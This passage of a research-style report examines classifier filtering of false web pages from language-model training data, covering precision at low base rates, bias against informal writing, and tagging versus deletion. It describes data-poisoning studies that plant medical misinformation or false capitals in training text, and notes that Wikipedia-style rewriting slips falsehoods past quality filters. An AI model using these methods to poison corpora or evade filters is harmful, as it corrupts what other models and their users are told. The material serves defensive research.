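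## What removing the flagged pages does to the corpus and to the model trained on it

Even with these repairs, a student will flag some true pages and miss some false ones. The number of true pages a developer loses for each false one removed depends largely on the *base rate*, the share of pages in the corpus that are false.

### How rare false pages may be

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made a rough estimate for Common Crawl in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took questions from four MMLU subjects, searched for pages matching the questions' keywords, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported the right answer, refuted it or did neither. The first three columns of figures show average page counts.

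| Subject | Support | Refute | Neither | Refuting share of all pages found | Refuting share of pages that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 20.72 | 0% | 0% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 27.55 | 0.5% | 6% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 24.47 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 25.53 | 0.8% | 8% |

The sample is narrow because the researchers chose subjects, such as world religions, whose questions contain very rare keywords. People who write about an obscure gene probably know their subject better than people who write about diets or elections. A page that answers the question correctly may also be wrong about everything else. The figures therefore measure how often pages contradict a textbook fact, which may be much less often than they contain a serious error.

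Still, a base rate of 0.5% is useful for a worked example. At that rate, 5,000 of a million pages would be false. A student that catches 80% of the false pages and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones would remove 4,000 false pages and 49,750 true ones. Its precision would be 4,000 / 53,750, or 7.4%. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false pages, the same student would have a precision of 94%.

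In general, if *π* is the base rate, *t* the share of false pages that the student catches and *f* the share of true pages that it wrongly flags, then

*precision = π t / (π t + (1 − π) f)*

The table keeps *t* at 80% and *f* at 5%.

| Base rate | Precision | True pages lost per false page removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 62 |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | 12 |
| 2% | 25% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 46% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.25 |

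To reach a precision of 50% at a base rate of 0.5%, the student could wrongly flag only 0.4% of true pages.

Low precision can be tolerable. The filter in the example removes 5.4% of the corpus and cuts the share of false pages from 0.5% to 0.1%. FineWeb-Edu's filter removed much more and still improved scores on knowledge tests. If the wrongly flagged pages were a random 5% of the true ones, a developer with trillions of tokens would lose little, because most of the facts on them also appear elsewhere. The damage is greater if the student consistently flags the same kinds of true pages.

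### Which pages go and which stay

A student that relies on style, as many misinformation detectors do, would make most of its false alarms on informal writing. Suppose 100,000 of the million pages are true but informal, such as forum threads, posts in dialect and pages by non-native writers. If the student wrongly flags 32% of these and 2% of the other true pages, removing the flagged pages deletes nearly a third of the informal true pages, even though the overall false-alarm rate is only 5%.

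*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes this risk for quality classifiers, which may remove good text in dialects, colloquial language and the language of particular social groups. FineWeb-Edu's weakness on tweets in African American English is a likely example. A truth filter could also remove facts that are recorded mainly in informal text. For example, the only correct explanation of a boiler's error code may be a badly spelled reply on a repair forum.

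Polished pages, by contrast, have an advantage. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting text in the style of Wikipedia raised the FineWeb-Edu student's average score in all 26 subject areas they tested. They warn that people could exploit this weakness to get material into training corpora. A language model can now rewrite any false claim in the same style for a fraction of a cent.

Filtering will therefore change the mix of false pages in the corpus. If 4,000 of the 5,000 false pages are crude and 1,000 are polished, a student that catches 95% of the crude ones and 20% of the polished ones catches 80% overall. It leaves 200 crude pages and 800 polished ones, so the polished share of the false pages rises from 20% to 80%.

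The share of well-written falsehoods on the web is probably rising. The crawl that Mohri and colleagues used ends before 2023 and probably contains little machine-written text, so its base rates may be out of date.

### Whether a large model needs the filter

Mohri and colleagues mainly tested whether filtering helps at all when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. Three each applied one rule, on language, repetition or common English words, and kept between 28% and 50% of the text. The other two reproduced the RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline pipelines and kept 13% and 2% respectively. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, often with many passes over the same text, and measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner corpora, including FineWeb-Edu.

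Unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low. With more compute, it eventually beat all five filters for models with at least 330 million parameters, but there was no sign that it ever would for a model with 15 million.

Even pages with their words in random order improved the large model (330 million parameters) when the researchers added them to its training data, at least for all but the largest amount. A model can still learn from a shuffled page that "France" and "Paris" are related. A large model may also have enough capacity to store the patterns of junk text without disturbing what it has learned from good text. If so, the capacity loss from junk text that Allen-Zhu and Li measured would matter mainly in small models.

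Larger samples required more training before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole crawl of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute they give for the largest known training runs and ten times what one forecast expects by 2030, so developers still have good reason to filter for now. The estimate covers only RefinedWeb and extends the trend from 10 billion tokens to a corpus 24,000 times as large.

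None of the five filters was designed to remove falsehoods. Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false text that looks just like good text. A model of any size will learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. They argue from the small MMLU sample that such text is rare in Common Crawl.

They also work out when a filter would help with it. In their simplified account, a large model answers a question by a weighted vote of the training text, in which passages that resemble the question count for more. Let *p* be the weighted share of this text that gives the right answer, *k_true* the share of the right text that the filter keeps, and *k_false* the share of the wrong text that it keeps. After filtering, the model gives the right answer with probability

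*p′ = p k_true / (p k_true + (1 − p) k_false)*

The filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the false text than of the accurate text. The next table shows this comparison for the invented student, which flags 20% of polished falsehoods and 32% of accurate informal pages.

| Case | Wrong text kept | Right text kept | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pages, error is rare | 20% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
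| Average pages, error is common | 20% | 95% | 50% | 83% |
| Polished errors, formal true pages | 80% | 98% | 50% | 55% |
| Polished errors, informal true pages | 80% | 68% | 50% | 46% |

A student with a precision of 7.4% can therefore improve the model's answers considerably, because the result depends on the two shares rather than on precision. But in the last row, filtering makes the model worse. This would happen on subjects where the truth is mostly in forum posts and the errors are in tidy articles, as might be true of a faulty product with a large marketing budget.

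The account also suggests that style-based filters remove the less harmful falsehoods. A sensational page about a miracle cure doesn't closely resemble a sober medical question, so it would have little effect on the model's answer even if it stayed in the corpus. A false claim written like a textbook would have much more effect, and the student tends to miss such claims.

### Evidence that false training text does harm

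Many researchers assume that errors in training data reappear in a model's answers. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists factual hallucinations among the results of low-quality data. Direct experiments support this assumption, although most use data with a much higher concentration of errors than the web has.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public training corpus, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but matched clean models on the standard medical benchmarks. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%.

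The filtered corpus in the example still has false pages at a rate of 0.1%, a hundred times that dose. The comparison is loose, because Alber and colleagues planted misinformation in a single field, while ordinary false pages are spread over every subject and often contradict each other. Even so, removing 80% of false pages offers little protection against someone who deliberately writes the kind of false pages that the filter misses. Alber and colleagues instead propose checking the model's answers against a database of medical relationships, a method that caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

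Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied what models do with a falsehood after learning it. They further trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text containing 1,000 false statements about each chosen country's capital. They trained control models the same way, but with the true capitals. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital in 96 to 100% of cases.

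The models then played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick one of eight city cards. The misled models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls' did, but to the true capital 3.3 to 26.4 points less often. The damage extends beyond repeating the false claim partly because a mixture of answers about the true and false capitals could point to a third city.

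A second experiment used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire offences of all kinds, and had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183.

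Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that paired the correct number, 24, with the phrase "arrests for arson" still led the model to claim arson arrests in 58% of its answers. Passages that paired the wrong number with an accurate description of the charges never led it to do so. A teacher that checks only names, dates and figures would therefore pass the passages that produced the false claim.

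Later training on the truth didn't always repair the damage. In one experiment, false capitals had replaced all the true ones in the training text. After correction, the models trained on that text preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was only 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models never trained on the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they do on the web, the corrected models scored 82.7%. These experiments used one small model and three runs each, so the exact figures are uncertain. They suggest that a model recovers much better when its earlier training text also included the truth, which is a reason to keep the filter from removing true pages.

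These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues. In the capital experiments, nearly all the relevant text was false, so *p* was close to zero. For most textbook facts in Common Crawl, *p* seems to be above 90%. A truth filter can therefore help most on subjects where false claims are common or where few pages mention the fact.

### Why ordinary benchmarks can't settle the question

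Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict text and answer simple benchmark questions, but these measures can miss factual damage. The poisoned medical models passed their benchmarks. A model that Tian and Rizoiu had trained on false capitals scored only 0.3 points below its control on MMLU, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The finding that models trained on unfiltered text eventually perform better therefore doesn't show that they are as truthful as models trained on filtered text.

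A better benchmark score doesn't prove that a truth filter works. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025; first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*) studied classifiers trained to tell a small set of good text from a web crawl. Keeping only the highest-scoring pages generally improved models on a science test but often made them worse at predicting the good text, so the filter can't have worked simply by selecting pages that resemble that text.

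The reason lies in what the classifier learns. An ideal classifier of this kind ranks a page *x* by the ratio

*P(x | good set) / P(x | crawl)*

A page can score highly because it is typical of the good set or because it is unlike the rest of the crawl. Much of the benefit comes from the second effect, which removes spam and badly formatted pages. In one experiment, researchers used a classifier to build a large set of good text, then trained a second classifier with that set as its examples of quality. A model trained on the second classifier's top 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained directly on the good set.

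Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality. If it does, training on high-scoring text should make a model better at predicting even low-scoring text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling its words, but not for the classifier's scores, which they conclude are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

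A developer who trains a classifier on reliable pages and ordinary web pages could easily make the same mistake. The filter would remove spam, benchmark scores would rise, and the developer might conclude that the corpus had become more truthful. A fairer test would compare the classifier with a general quality filter that removes the same amount of text. It should also include questions about claims that the flagged pages get wrong, since a truth filter should improve the model's answers to those.

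### Filtering by what the model already knows

Even perfect truth labels might not select the best text for every stage of training. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares ways of choosing text for *finetuning*, the shorter training that follows pretraining. Three models with about 7 billion parameters wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers split these texts into individual claims and removed doubtful ones with either an external or an internal filter. The external filter used MiniCheck to compare each claim with a Wikipedia article, while the internal filter used a probe on the model's own activations.

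The table shows the results for one of the models, Mistral, when it wrote biographies of people who weren't in the finetuning data.

| Finetuning text | Share of claims supported | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 27% |
| Model's own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 29% |
| Model's own text, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 28% |
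| Model's own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29% |

The internal filter did best even though the text it selected contained more errors than the externally filtered text. Across the three models and three subjects, its advantage over the external filter ranged from almost nothing to 8 points. This is probably because finetuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make confident claims about things it doesn't know. The claims that only the internal filter kept tended to be shorter and less detailed.

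Part of the improvement comes from the model writing shorter biographies and refusing more often. These changes raised the share of supported claims from 30% to 53% even when the claims kept for training were chosen at random. All the finetuned versions of Mistral were more accurate but made at most about a fifth as many claims per biography as the original model.

This result is a poor guide to pretraining, where a model acquires most of its knowledge. Finetuning mostly affects how the model uses that knowledge. A pretraining filter that kept only claims familiar to an existing model would discard the obscure true facts that the new model most needs to learn.

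### Deleting, down-weighting or tagging

Instead of deleting the flagged pages, a developer can down-weight or tag them. *Down-weighting* reduces their influence on training, either by sampling them less often or by shrinking their contribution to each update. *Tagging* keeps them at full weight and adds a marker, so that the model can learn to treat flagged and unflagged text differently.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared all three. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent three kinds of output: offensive text, personal information and badly formatted computer code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code. For tagging, they put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one in training, then started from the "good" marker when the model was in use. For down-weighting,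 they multiplied each sentence's contribution by

*weight = e^(score / β)*

where a higher score means better text and *β* controls how steeply the weight falls.

Tagging gave the best balance between reducing unwanted output and preserving general ability. It cut the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model did about as well as an ordinary one on most language tasks. Deletion also greatly reduced unwanted output, but on two of the three tasks it did the most damage to general ability, measured by how far the model's output differed from that of a much stronger model. Deletion did better than tagging on a programming test, though. Down-weighting was the least useful method, since it reduced unwanted output only slightly and clearly reduced ability.

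These results may not carry over to truth. Offensive words and bad formatting are visible in the text, so the scorer was probably right most of the time, whereas a student classifier judging truth would make many more mistakes. Korbak and colleagues also used the same scorer to mark the training text and to grade the output, so their experiment couldn't measure the effect of the scorer's mistakes.

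The invented student shows how each method handles such mistakes. The table gives the influence that each kind of page keeps in training.

| Treatment of flagged pages | False pages | All true pages | Informal true pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 20% | 95% | 68% |
| Give a quarter of the normal weight | 40% | 96% | 76% |
| Tag | 100%, with four-fifths tagged | 100%, with 5% tagged | 100%, with a third tagged |

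Down-weighting flagged pages removes less text than deleting them, but loses just as much true text for each unit of false text removed. Its advantage is that a fact found only on flagged pages doesn't disappear entirely. GPT-3's developers had a similar aim when they sampled pages by quality score. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) explains that this kind of sampling lets in some low-scoring pages to limit the effect of the classifier's biases.

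A developer could also set each page's weight to its estimated chance of being true. A flagged page in the example has a 7.4% chance of being false, so its weight would be 0.93. The flag is such weak evidence that this method would barely change the corpus.

Tagging loses the least information, because the model still learns from every page. A model that has read a myth can also recognise and correct it, and a developer can choose not to use the tags later. But if the tags follow style, prompting with the "reliable" tag will mainly make the model write in a sober style. Polished falsehoods that the student missed would also carry that tag. It is also unclear whether a model prompted for reliable text could recall a true fact it learned only from pages tagged "unreliable". An experiment could test this by training a model on invented facts, some treated as true and others as false, and giving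 them the wrong tags at a known rate.

Tagging also worked much better for Korbak and colleagues when they marked single sentences than when they marked whole documents. It would therefore work less well with a student that produces one score per page than with a probe that scores each sentence. The tags may not need to cover the whole corpus, since Google's developers got good results against toxicity in PaLM 2 by tagging only a fraction of the training text.

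Deletion makes sense only at a much stricter threshold if the student is as imprecise as the one in the example. If the student caught 30% of the false pages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the true ones, it would remove 1,500 false pages and 995 true ones, a precision of 60%. Most of the false pages removed would probably be crude cases, such as advertisements for miracle cures. Sentence-level tags seem better than deletion for the remaining doubtful pages, provided a small training run first shows that they make the model's answers more accurate and not just more formal.
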